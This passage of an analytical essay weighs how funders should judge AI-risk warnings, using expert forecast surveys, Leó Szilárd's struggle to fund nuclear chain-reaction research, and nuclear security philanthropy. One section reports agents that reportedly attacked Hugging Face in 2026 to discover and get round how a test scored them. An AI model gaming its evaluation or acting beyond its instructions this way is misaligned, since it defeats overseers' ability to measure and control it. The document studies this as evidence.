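The Forecasting Research Institute has since questioned experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, according to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts, and the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave roughly a 25 percent chance that two more of the ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI advances rapidly. When the question didn't assume rapid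 progress, both experts and superforecasters expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same. Forecasters can therefore doubt that AI will kill everyone and still expect it to do a good deal of harm.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Outsiders can check predictions as well as weigh opinions. Safety researchers had long predicted that AI systems would pursue the goals people gave them by means nobody had approved. Sceptics who regard AI as a controllable tool would expect this to happen rarely, if at all.

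The clearest case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to get round it. The OpenAI researchers in charge of the test did not know at the time, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

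Such behaviour therefore occurs, and it can affect a real company as well as a simulated one. The agents were trying to do well on a test, which is roughly the reason the theory gives, and nobody needs to suppose that they wanted to do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described it as partly what "AI doomers have worried about for a long time".

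The July attack does not settle whether catastrophe is likely. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who agreed with Coxon's warning, still said that the risk from today's models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. People discovered the attack, investigated it and paused some of their work, whereas extinction would require systems that people could not stop. It is also hard to tell how often agents behave like this, because uneventful tests do not make the news.

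How far the incidents should move an estimate depends on what someone expected beforehand, and they should most worry sceptics who were sure that a controllable technology would hardly ever cause them. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance of seeing such incidents by now if advanced AI is going to escape control. Someone who thinks careless testing would probably have produced them anyway might put the chance at 60 percent even if AI will stay controllable. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which raises a prior of 5 percent to about 7 percent. A sceptic who was sure such incidents would be rare if AI was controllable might have said 20 percent instead. The ratio is then 4.5, which raises the same prior to about 19 percent.

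Researchers questioned afterwards were still divided. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be good, and only 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely bad. The poll is too small, and its questions too different from the earlier ones, to show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind.

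### How far each source stands from the field

Most machine-learning authors work outside the safety field, but people with links to the field wrote the survey questions, and many respondents must have met its arguments in the news or from colleagues. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. They do, however, lack the motive that critics blame. In 2023, only 10.3 percent said they had been particularly interested in the impact of smarter-than-human machines. A median risk estimate near zero among the others would have strongly supported the critics, but AI Impacts did not find one.

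Superforecasters are further removed from the field, and their answers came close to what the critics would predict. The concerned experts in the institute's projects are less independent, since some of them may belong to the group the critics suspect. METR and Redwood are part of the safety field, so a critic may fairly discount their interpretation of the July attack. But their temperament has no bearing on whether the break-in happened, and OpenAI, which admitted it, had strong commercial reasons to wish it hadn't. Critics would have had a better case if agents had grown steadily more capable over several years while staying within their instructions.

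People further from the field give lower estimates of the risk. Fifty-nine people who attended a February 2026 summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Machine-learning authors gave 10 percent, with no deadline, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent for extinction alone. The differences in question wording explain some of this decline, but probably not most of it.

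Critics can say that the field attracts people who are easily alarmed, while its defenders can say that the people who know most are the most worried. To test these explanations, someone would have to choose sceptics at random, have half of them study the field's arguments, and compare their estimates with those of the rest. The project that paired sceptics with concerned people had no such comparison group, but its sceptics spent a long time with the arguments and barely changed their estimates. This makes it less likely that outsiders are unworried only because they don't know the arguments.

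## Leó Szilárd and the early funding of nuclear research

When experts disagree this much, a funder may fall back on judging the people who raise the alarm. MIRI warned against this, writing that nobody would want to set the research budget for nuclear security and containment "based primarily on how impressed you were with Leó Szilárd's temperament". MIRI was answering Cegłowski's charge of "AI cosplay", that believers manipulate people and seek power. Szilárd fits that charge better than MIRI explained, because he spent years pressuring officials and going over their heads.

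MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a 72-page study of Szilárd by Katja Grace, who also leads the AI Impacts surveys. People had cited him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology years in advance and reduced its dangers, and MIRI wanted to check whether that was true. The history also provides a way to test MIRI's sentence about budgets. Szilárd and his allies asked many people for money, and the replies give some idea of whether those people were influenced by his personality, his allies' standing or the physics.

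### An idea without an element

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that people who hoped to get power from transmuting atoms were expecting "the merest moonshine". Accounts differ on how final he meant this to be. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited the claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. But a biography of Rutherford quotes him saying that scientists were not likely "ever" to control atomic energy well enough to give it commercial value.

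Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. He recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968) that he was crossing Southampton Row in London when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an element emitted two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could split another atom, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings there would be about 10^24 neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. (According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilárd told the story twice, with slightly different details.) He had read H. G. Wells's novel about a war fought with atomic bombs, so he could imagine how people might use such a reaction.

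Szilárd had not yet found an element that could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because its published mass implied that the nucleus had enough energy to break apart, but that relied on a wrong figure for the mass of helium. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret. AI Impacts lists the patent among the few good examples of early action against a new kind of risk.

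Szilárd then wanted to hire somebody to test all 92 elements. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann understood the idea and tried to raise the £2,000 it would cost, but failed. A donor who met Szilárd at this time might have hesitated, because Szilárd was new to nuclear physics, had no laboratory, and spent his mornings thinking in the bath of a London hotel, from about nine until noon.

A donor who looked only at the physics would also have had reason to hesitate. For five years the sceptics were right about every element Szilárd proposed, including beryllium and, later, indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work.

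The donors' refusal may have done no harm. According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, he was later glad that he had not begun the search in Britain, because his results might have helped Germany build the bomb first.

### Ten percent

In January 1939 Szilárd learned from his friend Eugene Wigner that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. He immediately realized that the fragments should give off neutrons, and he wanted physicists to keep this from the Germans. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, passed the message to his colleague Enrico Fermi, who answered "Nuts!"

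Rabi and Szilárd went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10 percent. Rabi replied that this "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it", and said he would get excited if a doctor told him he had a 10 percent chance of dying of pneumonia.

Rabi and Fermi disagreed about what to do at 10 percent, not about the figure itself. Szilárd recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Temperament may explain why they chose differently, but it has no bearing on whether Rabi's point was sound.

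They could also test the estimate cheaply. Szilárd's wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor, and rented a gram of radium. Columbia gave him three months' use of a laboratory. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's group at Columbia and a team in Paris also found them, and the measurements suggested that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed.

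Suppose Fermi had thought that this result was certain if a chain reaction was possible and 20 percent likely if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 5, which would raise his estimate from 10 percent to about 36 percent. Any information about Szilárd's manners would have changed his estimate far less.

People who warn about AI still tell this story. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses it to argue that even a renowned expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. It sensibly does not conclude that every remote possibility deserves attention. But it calls Hitler Germany's "new chancellor" at the time of the exchange, when he had been in power for six years, and says that Fermi lost the argument about whether to publish.

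In Szilárd's account, Fermi at first accepted the majority's decision, but he got his way once the Paris team had published, and both Columbia groups' results appeared that April. The website also includes the question of what physical argument Fermi could have had. His argument was that a splitting nucleus seemed unlikely to release enough neutrons to keep the reaction going. This doubt was reasonable, since nobody had yet measured how many neutrons were released.

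### What moved the money

The sums that Szilárd and his colleagues sought before 1941 were tiny compared with what the government later spent.

| When | Possible funder | Sum | Outcome | What seems to have decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1930s | Weizmann's contacts | £2,000 | Nothing | No evidence yet, and an unknown physicist |
| Early 1939 | An inventor | $2,000 | A loan | Friendship |
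| Spring and summer 1939 | US Navy | Unspecified | Nothing | Fermi's Nobel Prize did not help |
| October 1939 | Union Carbon and Carbide | $2,000 worth of graphite, on loan | Refusal | No practical use in sight |
| October 1939 | Uranium Committee | $6,000 | Paid the next spring | Einstein's signature won the meeting |
| By November 1940 | US government | $40,000 | A contract for Columbia | New management in Washington |
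| From October 1941 | US government | Many millions | The bomb project | British calculations and the war |

By July 1939 Szilárd had concluded that uranium embedded in graphite was promising. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, a proper trial might need 50 tons of graphite and 5 tons of uranium, at a cost of about $35,000. Columbia was reluctant to pay, and the Army and Navy refused. Szilárd and Wigner drove to Long Island to ask Einstein to warn Belgium against selling uranium from the Congo to Germany. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to President Roosevelt, suggested a letter to the White House instead. Einstein signed a letter that Szilárd had drafted, dated 2 August, and Sachs delivered it on 11 October.

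Einstein had not heard that a chain reaction might be possible until his visitors explained it to him. He understood it quickly, so his signature was some evidence that the reasoning was sound, but he had no independent evidence and mainly contributed his reputation.

Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee, which met on 21 October. The physicists had planned to ask only for the government's approval, but somebody brought up money, and Szilárd said the graphite would cost $2,000 and further experiments might bring the total to $6,000. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, said it was naive to think that a new explosive would matter much, and that wars depended on the morale of the troops. Wigner replied that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps somebody should cut the Army's budget, and Adamson told them they could have their $2,000.

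Einstein's letter led to this meeting, but almost nothing happened afterwards, although people often credit the letter with starting the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. By Szilárd's account, nobody in the United States was experimenting on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the spring of 1940. In February he sent a paper on the uranium and graphite design to a physics journal, asked the editor to hold it back, and had Einstein tell the White House that it would be published unless somebody stopped it. This won the physicists a second meeting, and the $6,000 arrived at about the same time.

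In June 1940 officials based a funding decision on who the scientists were. A group of technical advisers, including Szilárd and Fermi, met to discuss spending about half a million dollars. The chairman told them he would dissolve the group at the end of the meeting. If the research failed, Congress might investigate, and it would look bad to have spent so much on the advice of people who were not American citizens of long standing. Szilárd, who was not a neutral witness, said this halted the American work for six months. If he was right, officials delayed the research because of where its advocates came from, though nothing about the physics had changed.

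The large sums followed a calculation made in Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out how much pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, a bomb would need. In the comments on *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein explains that others, including Szilárd and Fermi, had been thinking about slow neutrons, which suit a reactor better than a bomb. Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons and arrived at a few kilograms. The MAUD report, produced by a British government committee in 1941, raised the figure to 11 kilograms.

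Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, discussed the British findings with Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians, Hewlett and Anderson, place the fundamental decision to go ahead at that meeting. The British had underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, since the critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but they were right that a bomb was feasible.

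Szilárd was not essential to this step. Wellerstein says the idea of a uranium chain reaction became obvious to everyone once the Paris team published in April 1939. A funder who found Szilárd too irritating to listen to would soon have heard the same idea from other physicists.

The funding also depended on the war, not just the physics. General Leslie Groves, who took over the project in 1942, recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* that his engineers designed the plutonium plant at Hanford on the basis of a millionth of a pound of plutonium. The plant had two separation buildings, which he guessed had cost about $50 million each, and the second was only a backup. Few governments would have spent that much in peacetime on such limited evidence.

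### Groves's opinion of Szilárd

Groves disliked Szilárd almost from the start. On 28 October 1942 he drafted a letter, in the name of the Secretary of War, asking the Attorney General to intern Szilárd as an "enemy alien" until the war ended. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory where Szilárd worked, had tried to move him out and feared he would quit. According to Wellerstein, Compton and Szilárd came to an agreement. The Department of Energy credits a hasty telegram from Compton with stopping the letter.

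Groves had agents follow Szilárd instead. In June 1943 he ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results". Two years later he was still looking for grounds to charge Szilárd, but he found none he could use. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* includes a letter in which he asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser and once Szilárd's employer at Oxford, what the two men had discussed in 1943.

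Others also found Szilárd hard to work with. Compton, Bush and the chemist James Conant all fell out with him, and even his friend Wigner admitted that modesty "wasn't his quality". Groves accused him of manipulating people and called him "a distinct menace to our success". Groves used to give lunches in Chicago to keep Wigner happy, and complained that Szilárd would then drop into Wigner's office and undo the effect within ten minutes.

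Yet Groves never treated any of this as a reason to doubt the bomb. He thought one of its first advocates was untrustworthy and possibly an enemy agent, but he kept spending enormous sums to build it. Five weeks after Groves drafted the internment letter, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first sustained chain reaction while Szilárd watched. Groves let his opinion of Szilárd affect whom he trusted with secrets, but he judged the project on other grounds. MIRI thinks funders should behave the same way.

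But Groves could ignore Szilárd's character because he had measurements, calculations and many other physicists to rely on. Weizmann's contacts had none of these in the 1930s, so they had to decide partly by who was asking, and they could reasonably consider Szilárd's reputation. MIRI's comparison is therefore convincing for a funder in 1942, but much less convincing for one in 1934.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

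Cegłowski opens with the 1945 calculation that an atomic test would not set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and helium, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The fireball would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. If the reaction heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost heat, it would spread through the whole atmosphere.

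In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski says only that the question "occurred to someone". He doesn't need to name the person, because the calculation would have come out the same even if an anxious or self-important physicist had asked. So people settled the talk's first example of a technological doomsday entirely on the inside view.

Cegłowski gave two reasons for trusting the physicists. They understood the laws involved, and his audience knew they had been right because everyone was there to hear him. The first reason is better, since nobody would have been alive to attend a talk in 2016 if the physicists had been wrong.

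Nobody can do a similar calculation for advanced AI, which weakens the case for reassurance as much as the case for alarm. If the physicists of 1945 had been unable to work out whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they would have had a strong reason to postpone the test, no matter how odd the person who raised the question was.

Near the end of the talk he returned to the example. He compared people who worry about superintelligence to bomb scientists so absorbed in whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere that they forget they are also making nuclear weapons. In this comparison, surveillance and other misuses of AI correspond to the bomb itself, which did kill people. This is a fair warning about priorities, though the physicists of 1945 both checked the atmospheric risk and built the weapon. MIRI replied that attention to one kind of AI danger would probably draw attention to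 related ones. Neither he nor MIRI offered evidence on whether concern about one danger increases or reduces attention to others.

### The hindsight objection

Szilárd makes a good example because everyone knows he was right. His case shows that a manipulative, conceited man can be right about something enormously important, but not how often that happens. Someone looking back over a century of science would find a case like his whether one in five difficult people with an alarming idea turned out to be right or one in five hundred. His case therefore can't establish that temperament is weak evidence about whether someone's warning is true. That would require knowing whether such people are as common among those whose warnings came true as among those whose warnings didn't.

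Wigner was as convinced as Szilárd that the matter was urgent, though their temperaments differed. Groves described Wigner as so modest and shy that he seemed about to cry. Two people can't establish a pattern, but in this case the belief did not depend on temperament.

Scott Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten that the Rutherford story has the same form as the coffee argument. He was referring to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, in which Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. Alexander wrote that a hostile critic could restate it as "There is at least one thing that was possible", followed by the conclusion that superintelligent AI is possible too.

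Alexander doubted that the story should even make people humbler. Someone who is confident of losing the lottery need not reconsider on hearing about a winner, and experts who called perpetual motion impossible were right. MIRI used the story to criticise a way of setting budgets, not to predict anything about AI. Cegłowski didn't claim that difficult people are never right, so a single counterexample doesn't refute him.

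The two cases also differ in how soon the claims could be tested. Szilárd had his idea in 1933, saw the neutrons in 1939 and watched the reaction work in 1942. People who couldn't stand him had to take his word only until someone did the experiments, and the crucial one cost $2,000. Researchers can test parts of the case for AI risk, such as whether agents exceed their instructions, but they cannot safely test its conclusion. Funders therefore have to rely on other people's judgment for longer, which also makes those people's character matter for longer. Ord (2022), a study of the bomb's development, advises readers to treat that history as an account of "another traveller’s journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

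Roosevelt, Bush and Groves were also deciding how much to spend on making a bomb, whereas MIRI's sentence is about how much to spend on protecting people from one. Szilárd got the United States government interested in uranium, and it used the research to build the weapon he feared. His efforts to contain the danger mostly failed. He could not keep the neutron measurements secret in 1939, and his petition of July 1945 did not stop the government from using the bomb on Japan.

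## How nuclear security money is decided, and what this implies for AI safety

MIRI compares AI safety research to "nuclear security and containment". Today that mostly means keeping bomb material away from thieves and persuading governments to hold less of it. Governments and foundations have paid for this work for more than thirty years, and some of them have publicly explained why they started, continued or stopped funding it.

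### Bomb material in Russia

The Soviet Union left more than 40,000 nuclear weapons. Russia also had over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, pure enough for a bomb, at sites where guards were sometimes paid late. In 2000 the American energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former Senate majority leader, and Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel, to review the department's programmes for securing it. Their task force, part of the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, published *A Report Card on the Department of Energy's Nonproliferation Programs with Russia* in January 2001. The task force called the possible theft of Russian weapons or material the most urgent unmet threat to American security, and proposed spending up to $30 billion over eight to ten years.

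The task force listed incidents rather than estimating the probability of a theft. In late 1998 conspirators at a plant in Chelyabinsk tried to steal almost enough material for a bomb. That December the Russian authorities charged an employee of the weapons laboratory at Sarov with trying to sell bomb designs to agents of Iraq and Afghanistan for $3 million. As far as the task force knew, nobody had ever stolen weapons-usable material and got it out of Russia. To show how bad a successful theft would be, it described a bomb that would fit in a van and level lower Manhattan. It wanted the government to make a proper risk assessment, but thought the work should go ahead in the meantime.

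Much of the report is about what each programme could do with more money. One programme to improve security and accounting at Russian sites was ready to expand. The director of one laboratory said that, at its existing pace, the programme might need sixty years to secure everything at his facilities. A newer programme that found civilian work for weapons scientists would have had trouble spending a large increase. The task force also asked for criteria for success, an exit strategy, and enough access to Russian sites for Americans to check where their money went.

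A critic could have attacked this report by pointing to who was behind it. The department had commissioned a review of its own programmes, and the reviewers told it to spend more on them. One reviewer, Sam Nunn, had sponsored the 1991 law that started the American effort. These facts have no bearing on whether anyone tried to steal material in Chelyabinsk. But they were a fair reason to get a second opinion on how well the programmes were working, since Nunn, at least, had a stake in the answer.

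The warning did not lead to more funding. The Bush administration cut the department's programmes in Russia. Congress restored much of the cut for 2002 but added nothing beyond that, despite wide support for doing more (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

Securing nuclear material is still a small part of American nuclear spending. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads and tries to stop others from getting their own, has asked for $32.80 billion for 2027. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), $2.39 billion of this, about 7 percent, is for nonproliferation and counterterrorism. The part of that budget that secures material and catches smugglers would fall by 26 percent, to $391 million. NNSA explains the cut by saying it still has extra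 money from the year before.

The Department of Energy makes its case for the $2.39 billion in *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The overview names adversaries, including Russia, China, Iran and terrorists, but gives no probabilities. It then lists what the money would fund, such as shipping equipment to Norway to dilute the country's last highly enriched uranium. The department also promises to advance "American Energy Dominance", which has more to do with politics than with risk.

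Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), judges the people who spend the money by their record. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that overruns on NNSA's big construction projects had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since the last assessment, and delays from 9 years to 30. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that the civilian nuclear regulator had carried out none of the nine priority recommendations GAO had identified a year earlier, some of which were about securing radioactive sources. Findings like these are good reasons to replace managers or distrust their cost estimates, but not to conclude that stolen uranium is less dangerous.

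### Why MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation was for decades one of the main private donors in the field. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, it gave $100 million between 2015 and 2020, on top of $460 million in earlier grants. With the later grants, it aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material everywhere and eliminate the stockpiles. The foundation hoped that its grantees' research and informal diplomacy would help stabilise the world's nuclear treaties and norms by 2025, and that governments would then negotiate a global agreement by 2030.

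Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), working for the consultancy ORS Impact, assessed the plan in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*. They found that the grantees had developed credible proposals, kept governments talking to one another, and contributed to a few national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina. But they saw no clear path from these successes to either goal. The United States had pulled out of three major agreements, and talks on a treaty to end production had stalled for reasons it was not clear the grantees could fix. Grantees could brief officials in many departments but had little influence at the top of the Trump administration. Gienapp and colleagues also suspected gaps in the foundation's reasoning about how early results would lead to later ones.

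The evaluation was one of several things the MacArthur Foundation considered in its review. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge, linked that review to the decision to leave the field. The foundation spent about $30 million more and then stopped. Its final assessment, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, acknowledges that the programme ended while "global nuclear risks were heightened".

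MacArthur left the field while the danger was growing because it doubted that its grants would achieve what it wanted. Its published reasons did not include the grantees' motives or temperaments.

One can still question MacArthur's decision to leave. Gienapp and colleagues credited the grantees with slowing the decay of the treaties, and slowing a growing danger may be worth a lot even if no global agreement follows. The exit also left a funding gap that another donor could fill. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated the gap at about $5 million a year, even after counting new donors, in a field that was already highly neglected. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy that nuclear security had the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*).

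Between them, these funders considered how likely a disaster was, how bad it would be, whether money would make it less likely, and who could do the work. They were surprisingly vague about likelihood. Most of the detail in their documents is about what the money would do and who would spend it.

### John Mueller and the nuclear alarmists

People who warn about nuclear terrorism have met the same suspicion as people who warn about AI. The political scientist John Mueller gave the fullest version in *Atomic Obsession* (2009), subtitled "Nuclear Alarmism from Hiroshima to Al-Qaeda". In *Overblown* (2006), he had blamed politicians and a "terrorism industry" for inflating threats to national security. On this view, fear helps politicians get votes, agencies get budgets and experts get attention.

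Those points about motives would hold whether or not terrorists were close to getting a bomb. Mueller's better arguments are about probability. He pointed out that earlier experts and politicians had expected the bomb to spread much faster than it did. John F. Kennedy, for example, warned in 1960 that as many as 20 countries might have it within about four years, and even now only nine do. Mueller also listed about 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome, from finding a corrupt insider to setting off the finished bomb. If the group had an even chance at each obstacle, its chance of overcoming all 20 would be less than one in a million (0.5 to the power of 20).

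He also argued that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can do great harm themselves. His main example was Iraq, where he blamed such efforts for the sanctions of the 1990s and the invasion of 2003. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives either, and it is the kind a funder most needs to hear.

Multiplying the probabilities is open to challenge because the obstacles are not independent. A group skilled enough to overcome the first ten will probably do well at the rest. Suppose only one group in a hundred is competent, and it has a 90 percent chance at each step. It would overcome all twenty about 12 percent of the time, so the average chance across all hundred groups would be at least 0.12 percent, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure.

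Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, had answered this sort of scepticism before the book came out. In 2006 he published a mathematical model of nuclear terrorism, and his illustrative figures gave a 29 percent chance of an attack within ten years. He also argued that a much lower figure would justify action, since nobody would let a power station operate beside a large city if it had a 1 percent chance of blowing up in the next decade.

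Twenty years have passed without an attack. If Bunn's 29 percent had been right for both decades, the chance of this would have been about 50 percent (0.71 squared), whereas on Mueller's view it was almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2 in Mueller's favour, or less if security spending prevented an attack. Graham Allison, who sat on the Baker–Cutler task force, made a worse forecast than Bunn: he wrote in 2004 that America, on its current path, was more likely than not to suffer a nuclear terrorist attack within a decade. That failed forecast is a better reason to discount Allison's probabilities than any suspicion about his motives.

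### Where facts about people count

The dispute between Cegłowski and MIRI mixed up four questions: how much is at stake, whether anyone can do anything about it, whether the field does good work, and whom an outsider should believe. Nuclear funders have had to answer all four, and facts about people helped them much more with some questions than with others.

Such facts are weak evidence of how much is at stake. Physicists can measure what a few kilograms of plutonium will do, regardless of who is worried about it. Estimating how likely terrorists are to get the plutonium requires some expert judgment, so Allison's record is somewhat relevant there. But at most it gives a funder reason to disregard his opinion, and the funder would still have the Chelyabinsk case to consider.

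Success in reducing the danger often does depend on particular people. The Baker–Cutler plan needed Russian officials to open their sites, and MacArthur's plan needed grantees whom presidents would listen to. Szilárd's manner affected how well he could work with generals, but not whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Similarly, a safety researcher whom AI companies refuse to talk to may be right about the risk but a poor choice to negotiate with them.

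Evidence about people is most useful for judging the quality of research and choosing whom to fund. A funder should check whether applicants finish projects, publish disappointing results and listen to criticism. If the alignment researchers who called their own field insular are right, a funder should also look for grantees outside the usual circle and pay for independent review. A funder could accept everything MIRI wrote about Szilárd and still have good reasons to reject its grant application.

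Trust is separate because it affects the other three. If a funder can't assess the arguments, an adviser's poor research or bad forecasting record is a reason to rely on somebody else and to discount that adviser's estimates of the risk.

### What it would cost to save a life

An invented example shows how much such a discount matters. Suppose that a $1 billion programme would cut the risk of AI killing everyone by one percent of its value, so that a risk of 10 percent would become 9.9 percent. With 8.2 billion people alive, the cost of each life it can expect to save is:

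cost per life = cost of programme / (people × risk × share of risk removed)

At a risk of 10 percent, the programme saves 8.2 million lives on average, for about $122 each. The table gives the cost under other assumptions.

| Risk that AI kills everyone | Programme removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $1,220 | $122,000 |
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 | $1.2 million |
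| 0.01% | $122,000 | $1.2 million | $122 million |

For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. American regulators commonly treat around $10 million as a reasonable price for preventing one death.

Suppose a funder starts with the 10 percent risk estimate from the survey of machine-learning researchers, then decides that bias has inflated it tenfold. (The estimate is already generous, because the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment.) The cost per life saved rises from $122 to $1,220, which is still cheaper than the best charities, so the decision stays the same. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, the cost is about $3,200. A funder who could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each should prefer the AI programme as long as the risk is above about 0.24 percent. A second tenfold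 discount, to 0.1 percent, would therefore change that funder's decision, but a government applying its regulators' usual standard would still fund the programme.

The one percent is the less reliable number, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes. Overestimating the one percent tenfold raises the cost per life as much as overestimating the risk tenfold, but it could be wrong by much more than that. If the programme removed only a thousandth of one percent of the risk, saving each life would cost $122,000 even if the risk was 10 percent.

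The programme could also do harm, either by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up the race to build them, or by giving companies false confidence. If a funder thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the programme cuts the risk by one percent and a 40 percent chance that it raises it by the same amount, the average cut is only 0.2 percent and the cost is $610. If the two chances are equal, the programme has no expected benefit. Discounting the risk estimate for bias can shrink the benefit but never turn it into a loss. If the programme does more harm than good, the net harm is greater when the risk is higher.

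Doubt of this kind led MacArthur to leave. An applicant's interests also matter most on this question, because applicants usually supply the estimate of what the money will achieve. A funder who worries that safety researchers are biased should check those estimates for bias before arguing with the researchers about whether the risk is 10 percent or 1 percent.

The decision stays the same after a large discount only because so many lives are at stake. The Baker–Cutler plan would have been more sensitive to one. Suppose that a terrorist bomb would kill 100,000 people, and that $30 billion would halve the chance of one over a decade. With Bunn's 29 percent, the plan costs about $2 million per life saved, well within what regulators accept. At 1 percent it costs $60 million, far more than they accept, though counting the economic damage and the danger of a war would make the plan look better.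 Mueller's arguments about probability could therefore be decisive for a plan like this, as could learning that the experts exaggerate.

### Enormous numbers and tiny probabilities

Cegłowski distrusted this style of reasoning. On Idle Words, he called "enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities" the hallmark of AI alarmism, and said people could use this parlour trick to talk themselves into doing strange things. MIRI replied that history does have pivotal moments, but that doesn't answer his objection to the multiplication.

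Bostrom gives a clear example of what Cegłowski had in mind. In a 2013 paper he supposed that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives on average. With stakes this high, almost any project that might affect the risk looks worthwhile. Neither a discount for bias nor evidence that the risk is very small could change the decision, so this method doesn't help a funder decide which projects to reject.

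The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the enormous numbers themselves. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argued that such calculations neglect all the later risks that humanity would have to survive to enjoy its long future. An earlier paper, *High Risk, Low Reward*, shows how much this can matter. In its simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The value of the future is then:

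v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r

If a programme removes a share f of this century's risk, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. For those who survive it, this century and everything after it are worth v / r. The programme is therefore worth:

f × r × v / r = f × v

Removing one percent of this century's risk is worth one percent of a century, whether the risk is large or small. A higher risk gives the programme more to prevent but also shortens the future it protects, and these two effects cancel out. The result would change if humanity were in an unusually dangerous period that a much safer one would follow. Many people who work on existential risk believe this, but Thorstad doubts that they have good enough reasons.

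Thorstad's result means that a funder shouldn't rely on trillions of future people to make up for weak evidence. The work still has value, because one percent of a century of human life is a great deal.

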